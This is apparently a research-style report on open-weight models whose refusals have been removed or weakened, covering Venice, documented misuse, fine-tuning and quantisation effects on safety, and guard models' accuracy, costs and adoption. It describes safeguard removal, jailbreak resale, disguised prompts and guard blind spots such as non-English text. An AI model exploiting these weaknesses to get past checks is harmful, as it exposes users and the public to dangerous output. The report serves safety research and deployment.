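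Some of Venice's 3.5 million users may have come for privacy rather than for a model without refusals, since the company promotes privacy at least as heavily. Venice says it keeps no record of prompts and stores conversations on the user's own device. Proudman told SiliconANGLE that people now ask chatbots about their health, legal problems and relationships, and that one breach or subpoena could expose all of it. People with those worries may not care whether the model refuses anything. Venice also offers more than 200 models, including mainstream ones, so its total of 1.3 trillion tokens a month doesn't show how much people use the stripped ones.

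Many of Venice's customers may have used a stripped model without choosing one. Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* describes a later joint model, which Venice introduced as Venice Uncensored, the default for all users. Venice says it has some safeguards against illegal activity, so it combines stripped models with its own protections. It is hard to judge from outside how well those protections work, particularly if the company doesn't store prompts.

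### Documented misuse

The best-documented case is Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users on the chat platform Discord. Lin and colleagues worked out from users' discussions that two of its models were Dolphin models. The service had renamed them, which the researchers think was meant to hide their origin. Muah.AI has reportedly hosted role-play prompts that involve child sexual abuse. It forbids these prompts and has begun removing them, but some users have disguised theirs to get past the rules. The service also offers GPT-4 and other models to customers who pay more, so the evidence doesn't show which model answered any particular prompt.

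Some people also appear to offer stripped models for crime. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of models on their list and found 32 listings that mentioned them. Twenty promoted applications, mainly for sexual role-play, malicious code or hacking. In the other 12, experienced users explained how readers could build their own. The search would have missed any seller who hid the model's name, as Muah.AI did. None of the listings shows that a buyer committed a crime.

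*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service that can generate malware. Sophos, the security company that found it, warns in *Devil's advocate* that such services let people with less technical skill commit cybercrime. But a seller who advertises "uncensored" AI may not be using a stripped model. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that one service marketed to criminals was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, xAI's hosted model.

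The remaining reports are anecdotes, as NPR acknowledges. Several accounts on X claimed to have made pornography with abliterated models. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a member who wanted help with scam calls. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a building. That claim rests on the person's own word, and "uncensored" doesn't identify the model.

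Even a confirmed case wouldn't show how much the missing refusals mattered. NPR notes that people have also used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. To find out whether removing the safeguards mattered, an investigator would need to get the user's prompts and run them on the original model too. If the user ran the stripped model on a private computer, the prompts may exist only there.

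## Does ordinary fine-tuning or compression weaken safety by accident?

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, sometimes severely, and so can some kinds of compression. The 4-bit format that many home users run seems to do little harm, as does merging models that all refuse harmful requests. Nobody knows how often refusals weaken by accident in the models people download, because hardly anyone has tested those models.

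### The original finding

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on popular public data sets. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Two of the data sets, Alpaca and Dolly, consist of general instructions with helpful answers, and a third, LLaVA-Instruct, is used to train models to discuss images. The researchers trained the models for one pass through each data set and used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

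They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many replies got the worst score.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
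| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Harmless data did much less damage than explicitly harmful data, 100 examples of which raised Llama's rate of harmful responses to 80%. But people who train on harmful examples expect that result, unlike the developer Qi and colleagues imagine, who fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high school students, trusts its original safety training and never checks whether it still works.

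### Newer models

The effect can be much larger in later models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models on only 100 random examples from Alpaca. The share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training beforehand didn't help much. Two versions of Llama that had received it went from no unsafe answers to 59.6% and 85.7%.

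However, these figures come from harsh training, which also made the models worse in general. The models went through the examples five times, and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama. Llama's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, barely better than guessing, so most people would discard that model.

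A gentler method called LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. After 100 examples, Llama trained this way gave unsafe answers 2.4% of the time, less than before. After 5,000 examples, the figure was 44.8%, though the knowledge score had dropped by only about three points. This result is more worrying than the 75.4%, because the model would still seem to work well. Qwen gave unsafe answers 9.1% of the time after the same training.

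Fine-tuning also weakens refusals in newer model families, but not with every kind of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the Alpaca data set raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to 18.8%. In the same study, OLMo-2-13B complied with 29% to 48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Dolly, 19% to 29% after Alpaca, about a quarter after maths problems and 7% to 12% after programming exercises. Fine-tuning another model on maths and medical questions had almost no effect on its refusals.

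*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that even LoRA training on maths problems substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though harmful data did more damage. The effect of fine-tuning also varies by chance. The range for OLMo after Dolly comes from three runs that differed only in their random starting point, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found similar variation across 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. A developer who tests one version can't assume that the next will behave the same way.

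### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

According to the review in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), one common explanation for why fine-tuning can weaken safety is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A reply that begins with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal. Helpful training examples rarely begin that way, so training on them makes the model less likely to do so, even when the request is harmful.

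Guo and colleagues found good evidence for this by forcing fine-tuned models to begin their answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The share of unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with the most extra safety training, and from 85.7% to about 35% in a version with less of that training.

Models still seem to recognise harmful requests after later training, which is often said to "overwrite" safety training. In the study of Qwen3 and OLMo-2, a simple classifier read the fine-tuned models' activations and, given one harmful and one harmless prompt, ranked them correctly more than 99.8% of the time. Fine-tuning apparently weakens the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

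Guo and colleagues place the damage in the last layers. Copying the final layer's activations from the intact model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. But the final layer's activations almost determine the next word, so copying them would probably restore refusals wherever the damage was.

Another theory is that fine-tuning weakens safety because particular examples pull the weights in the opposite direction from safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. The model still gave unsafe answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on random examples.

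### Quantised copies

Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on laptops and phones are usually copies quantised to 4 bits. If quantisation removed refusals, it would affect many people who have never fine-tuned anything and think they are running the original model.

The effect of compression depends heavily on the format. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The refusal rate never changed by more than 3 percentage points in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit version of the GGUF format, but it changed by up to 16 points at roughly 2 bits.

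Two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, did far worse. In seven of 11 copies, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved, so a check of answer quality alone would have missed the problem. Refusals fell most in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama in the comparison.

Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that 4-bit copies can also become stricter. One copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. A copy of Qwen2.5-3B became less safe, though mainly when Kaya forced it to begin with the first few fragments of a compliant reply. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change, and neither did any 8-bit copy. The changes in Llama and Qwen2.5 appeared in one 4-bit format, but another, Q4_K_M, had no significant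 effect on either model.

To find the cause, Kaya changed the models' weights by the same amount as 4-bit rounding does, but in a random pattern. On average, this had almost no effect on refusals. When Kaya reversed the actual rounding errors, so that weights that had been rounded up moved down instead, the change in behaviour also reversed. The result therefore depends on which way particular weights round. This helps explain why Llama-3.2-3B became stricter in one of Kaya's copies, while its refusal rate fell by more than 20 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies. It also means that we can infer little about one 4-bit copy from a test of another.

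Some programs also compress the working memory that a model builds up during a conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that storing this memory at 4 bits changed refusal rates by less than five percentage points. At 2 bits, Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%.

### Merges

There is less evidence on merging, but it is mostly reassuring. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), researchers combined five task-specific models in pairs, and all ten merged models still refused nearly every plainly harmful request. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merged models that all kept refusal but largely lost another skill, classification.

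Merging models risks weakening safety mainly when one of them is already unsafe. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* cites earlier work in which one unsafe model compromised a merge with safe ones. A person who merges models may not know that one of them lost its refusals in an earlier round of fine-tuning. Merging can also restore safety, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that adds back some of the safety that fine-tuning removed.

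### Tests of real derivatives

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers modified themselves, but *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested 12 small models from Hugging Face. Each was based on Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B and was compared with the official chat model. The 12 included an abliterated model, a base model and a model trained on harmful data, so the paper's averages don't measure accidental damage. The table shows the other nine. The safety score is the average share of safe replies across five sets of harmful prompts.

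| Model | Purpose | Change in safety score, points |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation | −14.2 |
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Using software tools | −5.7 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Using software tools | −1.1 |
| DynaGuard | Guard model | +0.5 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 |
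| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using software tools | +18.5 |

Six of the nine models were less safe than the official model, but the median loss was only 2 points. The model whose safety score rose the most also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. These results show no sign of the collapse that Guo and colleagues produced in the laboratory.

The largest loss may come from the choice of starting model rather than from fine-tuning. At the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, the weights of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct differ from those of the official chat model by 18.3%, as much as the base model's do. The other Llama derivatives differ by less than 4%. The makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct therefore probably started from the base model, which had no refusals to lose. Aegis-SFT-DPO's maker did, however, train it on a data set about content safety.

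Even these modest figures are uncertain. The three AI models that judged the replies all agreed on only about 22% of them. Every tested model also received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which could hide losses in safety. The researchers chose mostly well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than average.

A random sample of ordinary fine-tuned models would be much more informative, but nobody seems to have tested one. The gap matters because there are so many of these models. Han and Takahashi found 3,353 fine-tuned derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B alone, almost as many as the 3,471 original stripped models that 10a Labs counted across all families. If even a modest share of ordinary derivatives have lost most of their refusals, accidental loss could affect more users than deliberate removal. Most of those users may never make a harmful request, but a company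 that offers such a model to the public can't assume that. No count includes the models that companies fine-tune for themselves and never upload.

### Do makers check?

Few makers of derivatives write anything about safety. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 derivatives of four small models, filtered their descriptions by keyword, and had an AI model read those that remained. It identified 147 derivatives (5.5%) whose descriptions documented an intention or measure related to safety. Some of the 147 may have had their refusals removed, because descriptions announcing the removal also counted. The count may also miss makers who tested their models for safety but didn't mention it.

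Descriptions of the most popular models mention safety more often, but many give little detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found safety-related sections for 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Many of these sections only warn that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how it was tested or when its safeguards fail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65 of 100 descriptions mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. A developer who picks a fine-tuned model from Hugging Face will therefore rarely learn from its description whether it still refuses any requests.

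### Cheap remedies

The simplest precaution is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate of harmful replies after training from 31.8% to 21.8%, still well above the original 5.5%. Adding more made little further difference, with rates of 19.7% for 500 examples and 22.1% for 1,000. *AsFT* (2025) found that methods of this kind work well only within a narrow range of learning rates.

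Repairing the model afterwards seems to work better. Guo and colleagues gave their damaged models a short round of safety training. Ten safety examples were enough to reduce unsafe answers to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were needed after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly held up, but those tests don't measure whether the repaired models refuse too much. To check that, a maker would also need to test them with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

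Han and Takahashi offer a repair that needs no further training. They find a safety direction in the official chat model and strengthen it in the derivative's weights. The arithmetic is much the same as in abliteration, except that the direction is added instead of subtracted. Finding the direction for a small model takes a minute or two on one graphics card, and the same patch can then be applied to other derivatives of that model. The patch raised the average safety score by 8.5 points for the Llama derivatives and 3.5 for the Qwen ones, but it also made both groups about 2 points more likely to refuse harmless requests. Results for individual models varied widely. Sushi-Coder's overall score, which also covers cybersecurity, needless refusals and general ability, rose by only 0.1 points.

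## What does a guard model do, and what does running one cost?

Unlike fine-tuning to restore refusals, adding a guard model doesn't change the original model's weights, so a deployer can add one whether or not the refusals are intact. Checking a million exchanges can cost a few hundred dollars in computing, but the guard's mistakes can easily cost the deployer more.

### One exchange, step by step

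Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot on an open-weight model and adds Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Before a patient's question reaches the chatbot, the application puts it into a longer prompt for the guard. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe the prompt's four parts: a numbered list of hazards, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation itself, and the format for the answer. The first line of the guard's answer is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the hazards by number.

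If the guard labels the question unsafe, the application normally doesn't send it to the main model. Otherwise the main model writes a reply, and the application gives the guard a second prompt containing the question and the reply. The guard needs the question because a reply such as "yes, twice a day" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. The application then shows the reply or blocks it. The guard only produces a label, so a deployer could also log the exchange or send it to a member of staff.

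Some deployers check only prompts or only replies. According to Meta's notes on Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces, checking prompts stops harmful requests early but also blocks questions that the main model would have answered safely. Checking replies gives the main model a chance to answer them. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more unsafe replies than checking replies did, but it also led to more refusals.

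The list of hazards is ordinary text, so a deployer can edit it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives 14 hazards for Llama Guard 4, including violent crimes, false information about voting, and specialised medical, financial or legal advice. The clinic's chatbot would constantly trigger the advice hazard, so the clinic would delete or rewrite it. Inan and colleagues prepared the original model for such changes. In some training examples, they deleted the hazards that the text violated from the list and changed the label to "safe", which taught the model to judge only by the hazards listed.

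*ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a Google guard model that checks for one hazard at a time. The prompt contains a single rule, such as a ban on hate speech, and the model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the message breaks it. A deployer screening for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content therefore has to run four checks, but gets a separate result for each.

### From a label to a score

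A guard model is a language model, so it gives every possible next word a score. Only the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" matter here, and a deployer can convert them into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(score for "unsafe") / [exp(score for "unsafe") + exp(score for "safe")]

Taking the exponential makes both numbers positive, and dividing each by their sum makes the two probabilities add up to 1. If "unsafe" scores 1 and "safe" scores 2, the exponentials are about 2.72 and 7.39, and the probability of "unsafe" is 2.72 / 10.11, or 0.27. The guard would label this message safe, because "safe" is the more likely word.

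ShieldGemma applies the same formula to "Yes" and "No", with two optional adjustments that Google did not use in its published tests. One divides the scores by a constant, which can make the probabilities less extreme, and the other moves every probability towards one half.

A deployer can use the probability to set its own threshold for blocking messages. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same result as the label. A companion app for teenagers might block everything above 0.2, including the message that scored 0.27, while a company that tests computer security might block only messages scoring above 0.8. ShieldGemma's developers recommend adjusting the threshold because the model may be too cautious.

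Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, found no clear evidence that guard models' scores can be read as literal probabilities, so a score of 0.27 can't be taken to mean that 27% of such messages are harmful. To choose a sensible threshold, a deployer has to test several on a hand-labelled sample of its own messages. Software can prevent this by omitting the score. The tool described on Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page, for example, runs the model but returns only the label.

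### Why most alarms can be false

If an application receives a million messages and 1% are harmful, a guard that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will catch 9,000 harmful messages and miss 1,000. It will also block 29,700 harmless ones. Only 23% of its 38,700 alarms will be right, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

The table compares this case with two others, also invented. In the second, the deployer has raised the threshold, so the guard catches 70% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In the third, the guard and threshold are the same as in the first, but 10% of the messages are harmful.

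| Case | Caught | Missed | Harmless messages blocked | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% harmful, original threshold | 9,000 | 1,000 | 29,700 | 23% |
| 1% harmful, higher threshold | 7,000 | 3,000 | 4,950 | 59% |
| 10% harmful, original threshold | 90,000 | 10,000 | 27,000 | 77% |

A guard is therefore most useful where harmful messages are common. If someone only used a model to summarise their own email, nearly every message the guard flagged would be harmless.

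The rate of false alarms also depends on the kind of text the guard checks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of a simulated robot's harmless tasks when it ran at the perception stage and 18.39% when it checked the robot's detailed plans. The researchers suggest that the action verbs in a plan look riskier out of context.

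### The models that followed

Later guard models can handle more languages, images and rules that deployers write themselves.

| Guard model | Developer and date | Parameters | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta, December 2023 | 7 billion | Editable list of six hazards |
| ShieldGemma | Google, July 2024 | 2, 9 and 27 billion | Separate score for each hazard |
| Granite Guardian | IBM, from October 2024 | 2 to 8 billion | Checks for unsupported answers |
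| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, April 2025 | 12 billion | Images as well as text |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba, 2025 | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | "Controversial" label, checks during writing |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, October 2025 | 20 and 120 billion | Reasons about the deployer's own policy |

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) extended guard models beyond harmful content. Its model can also check whether a chatbot's answer addresses the question and whether the documents the chatbot was given support that answer, so it could be useful to a company that isn't worried about harmful requests. The April 2026 version can either give a score immediately or reason first, according to IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026). Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images.

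Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) addresses disagreement about what is harmful. The developers trained versions of the guard on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and used the label "controversial" for texts that these versions classified differently. A deployer can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). This is simpler but less precise than choosing a numerical threshold.

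Most guards check a reply only after it is complete. One variant of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the main model writes it, and flags the reply when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. In 86% of test replies, the first flagged token was in the sentence that human reviewers had marked as the start of the problem.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard gives deployers the most freedom to write their own rules. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which no standard list of hazards covers. The forum writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether each post breaks it. OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. Few small deployers have that many examples, so a written policy may be their only practical choice.

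### How accurate are they?

Tests of guard models often use two measures, recall and the F1 score. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. The F1 score combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful, and it is high only if both are high.

Kang and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons, testing 19 guards. They collected more than 150 policy documents from areas such as finance, law and social media, and had uncensored models write texts that broke specific rules. They also created similar texts that followed the rules, so that a guard couldn't succeed just by spotting alarming words. The table shows recall for four of the guards.

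| Guard model | Messaging and posting platforms | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 3.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 44.1% | 51.9% | 44.6% | 46.8% | 53.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 29.6% | 10.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 51.9% |
| Granite Guardian, 3 billion | 81.6% | 79.3% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 90.0% |

Llama Guard 4 caught 65.8% of the harmful legal texts, but its F1 score of 56.6 implies that only about half of the texts it flagged were harmful. The researchers paired harmful texts with harmless ones, so flagging texts at random would have done about as well. The small Llama Guard 3 also did about as well as random flagging in all five columns. Meta still recommends that model for phones and similar devices, where a larger guard wouldn't fit.

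The lowest scores probably reflect which hazards the guards were built to detect as much as how well they detect them. For example, the EU AI Act bans some uses of social scoring, but Meta's list of 14 hazards doesn't include social scoring. A deployer who needs to enforce such a rule would have to add it to the list. The texts were also synthetic, and some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company. Even so, a small guard can do well on the same material, as Granite Guardian did.

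Specialist language causes another kind of failure. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide large "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead investors. A general guard may not recognise this meaning. The researchers trained a guard on financial, medical and legal material and tested it on 2,275 examples labelled by experts. It beat WildGuard, a well-known general guard, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies. The researchers also built the test, which probably favoured their guard.

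Newer guards have better published scores, but their developers reported most of them. Alibaba reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its largest Qwen3Guard on seven English sets of prompts, compared with 75.9 for Llama Guard 4 and 70.4 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. The 90.0 uses whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each set, but a deployer has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, an older competitor.

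OpenAI tested its guard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. Its *Technical Report* (2025) gives 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard and 43.6% for the smaller one. The measure is strict, and even OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5 scored 43.2%. An independent study, *CorrectGuard* (2026), found that the accuracy of Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard differed substantially.

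### Languages

Many guards work much worse outside English. Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard only on English examples, and Google generated ShieldGemma's synthetic training data in English. In Meta's own tests on chatbot replies, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful replies in English but 43% across seven other languages. False alarms also fell, from 11% to 3%.

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. In Alibaba's tests on one multilingual set of prompts, the largest version in strict mode had an F1 score of 92.1 in English and averaged 83.9 across 30 less common languages. WildGuard scored 93.9 in English but only 17.3 in Arabic. A deployer that chose WildGuard based on its English results could have very little protection when users write in Arabic.

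### Computing costs

A deployer can run a guard on its own machine or pay a company to host it. In late November 2026, OpenRouter listed Llama Guard 4 at $0.18 per million tokens. If a user sends 300 tokens and the main model replies with 900, the guard processes 300 tokens to check the user's message and then 1,200 to check the reply, because the second check includes the message too. The total is 1,500 tokens per exchange, or $270 for a million exchanges.

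The list of hazards adds to this cost because the application sends it with every check. Meta's full descriptions of all 14 hazards come to very roughly 650 tokens, and sending them twice per exchange would raise the cost to about $500 per million exchanges. A deployer can save most of the difference by sending only the hazards' names, but then it can't tell the guard model what each hazard does and doesn't cover.

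The same million exchanges would cost $870 on the stripped Mistral model that Venice sells. The guard would add 31% to 58% to that, a small sum for most businesses. Staff time could cost far more, since spending one minute on each of the 38,700 alarms in the first invented case would take 645 hours.

Guard models that reason cost more to run because they generate reasoning text before each decision. OpenAI limits this cost by using small, fast classifiers to select the content that needs closer review. Even so, its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

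### Delay and memory

OpenRouter's fastest provider typically takes 0.22 seconds to run Llama Guard 4. Users would hardly notice that delay before a reply, but checking the reply itself can cause a much longer wait. Chatbots usually show text as they write it. If the application holds back a 900-token reply until the guard has checked all of it, and the main model writes 50 tokens a second, the user waits 18 seconds to see any text.

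The application could instead check the unfinished reply after every 32 tokens. An ordinary guard has to start from the beginning each time, so it would process about 13,000 tokens of reply rather than 900. The variant of Qwen3Guard that checks text as it is generated avoids this repetition. In Alibaba's tests, it scored about two points lower on average than the ordinary version.

On a home computer, memory is often the main obstacle. Hugging Face says Llama Guard 4 needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. TechInformed reports that the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a 16-gigabyte card, but so does gpt-oss-20b, and a card of that size can't hold both at once. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters and takes up about 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. In Alibaba's tests, it outperformed several guards more than ten times its size, so a home user who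 wants a guard doesn't necessarily need better hardware.

### Licences

Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and the latest Granite Guardian have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and change the models and sell products built on them. Llama Guard has Meta's own community licence. Hugging Face users have to request access before downloading it, which makes it slightly harder to obtain than the stripped models in Ollama's library.

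## How many deployers run a guard model?

Nobody seems to have counted the deployers who run a guard model, although researchers have published three censuses of stripped models. Partial evidence suggests that few people who run models at home use guards, and that a sizeable minority of companies use some kind of filter, often one from a cloud provider. Guard models get one to eight downloads for every thousand downloads of the chat models they are closest to. By mid-2026, 43% of companies that rent models through Amazon's Bedrock service had set up at least one guardrail.

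### Downloads

In June 2026, Hugging Face showed 1.03 million downloads in a month for Prompt Guard, a small model from Meta. Llama Guard 4 had 74,419 downloads in April, according to CloudPrice's price-comparison page *Llama Guard 4 12B*. It had 774,344 in its first year, or about 65,000 a month, so interest in it seems steady. OpenAI's guards had far fewer downloads than its chat models, according to the repositories *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* and *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. Some older guards have almost no downloads. For example, a compressed version of the smallest Llama Guard 3 had nine in a month on Hugging Face.

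| Guard model | Downloads in a month | Month (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 1.03 million | June |
| Llama Guard 4 | 74,419 | April |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 59,013 | June |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 5,595 | August |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 2,490 | June |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, compressed | 9 | June |

The other guard models judge whether a text is about subjects such as bombs or self-harm, but Prompt Guard looks for attacks on the application. These include jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads. A company whose assistant can open customers' files has good reason to worry about injections, even if it doesn't mind what the assistant writes. Prompt Guard's lead may therefore mean that deployers care more about attacks on their own systems than about harmful answers.

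Deployers may also choose Prompt Guard because it takes much less compute to run. It has 86 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama Guard 4. Repeat downloads by one company's servers could account for a large part of the million.

### Guards compared with chat models

Comparing a guard with a chat model from the same developer gives a better idea of how common guards are. Llama Guard 3 was designed to support Llama 3.1, and OpenAI built its two guards from the two gpt-oss models.

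| Guard and chat model | Where and when | Guard downloads | Chat model downloads | Guards per 1,000 chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Llama 3.1 | Ollama, total to December 2025 | 138,500 | 107.6 million | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, gpt-oss-20b | Hugging Face, one month | 59,013 | 7.4 million | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, gpt-oss-120b | Hugging Face, one month | 5,595 | Over 3 million | Under 1.9 |

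The gpt-oss ratios are approximate because the figures for the guards and the chat models come from different months. OpenAI's guards can also sort other text, such as forum posts, so some people who download them have no chatbot to protect. The smaller guard had only 8,200 downloads for home computers by August 2026, according to LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*.

These ratios may be lower or higher than the share of deployers who run a guard. Someone may try ten chat models and settle on one guard, which can check the output of all ten, or may protect a Llama model with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Both would make the ratio lower than the true share. Researchers who download guards only to test them raise the ratio, and Kang and colleagues alone compared 19 guards. Even if the true share were ten times the ratio, it would be between about 1% and 8%.

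Ollama's newest figures give the misleading impression that guard models have become much more widely used. Ollama showed 30,600 pulls for Llama Guard 3 in March 2025, and a mirror of its registry showed 138,500 that December. By June 2026, the total had reached 945,700. Pulls therefore averaged about 12,000 a month from March to December 2025 and about 135,000 a month from then to June 2026.

Llama Guard gained 807,200 pulls between December and June. Automated pulls added about 800,000 to some forgotten models in Ollama's library over roughly the same months, so nearly all of Llama Guard's growth in 2026 is probably automated.

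Ollama showed 864,400 pulls for Google's ShieldGemma in May 2026. Subtracting 800,000 for automated pulls leaves about 64,000, but this is only a guess without an earlier count. With no automated pulls, IBM's *Granite guardian models* page had 683 after eight months. Few people may come across that page because it is on IBM's own Ollama account, but huihui-ai's version of gpt-oss with its safety measures removed is also on a user account, and it had 37,800 pulls.

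Before the automated pulls began, six models labelled "uncensored" in Ollama's library had 4.0 million pulls in total, 29 times as many as Llama Guard 3, though some had been available for longer. Most people who use Ollama run models for themselves. Someone who wants an uncensored model benefits from it immediately, while a guard model would mostly hinder them.

### Hosted guards and software libraries

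Download counts don't include most use of guard models through hosted services. Cloudflare offers Llama Guard 3 as a hosted service (*llama-guard-3-8b*), and at least three companies offer Llama Guard 4 this way.

The public figures for hosted use are small, however. In late November 2026, OpenRouter's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page listed 226 million, 140 million and 72 million tokens for the three applications that used the guard most. All the amounts on the page add up to about 741 million, so these three account for about 59% of the listed use. At 1,500 tokens per exchange, the figure used earlier to estimate costs, the total is enough to check roughly half a million exchanges. A chatbot with 50,000 users would produce as many if each user asked ten questions. The page doesn't say what period the totals cover.

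Developers can also install a software library that runs several kinds of check. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails had 479,164 downloads in 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* in late November 2026. LLM Guard, a similar library, had 266,751 in a month, according to pepy.tech's *llm-guard*, and Meta's LlamaFirewall had 6,256, according to PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall*.

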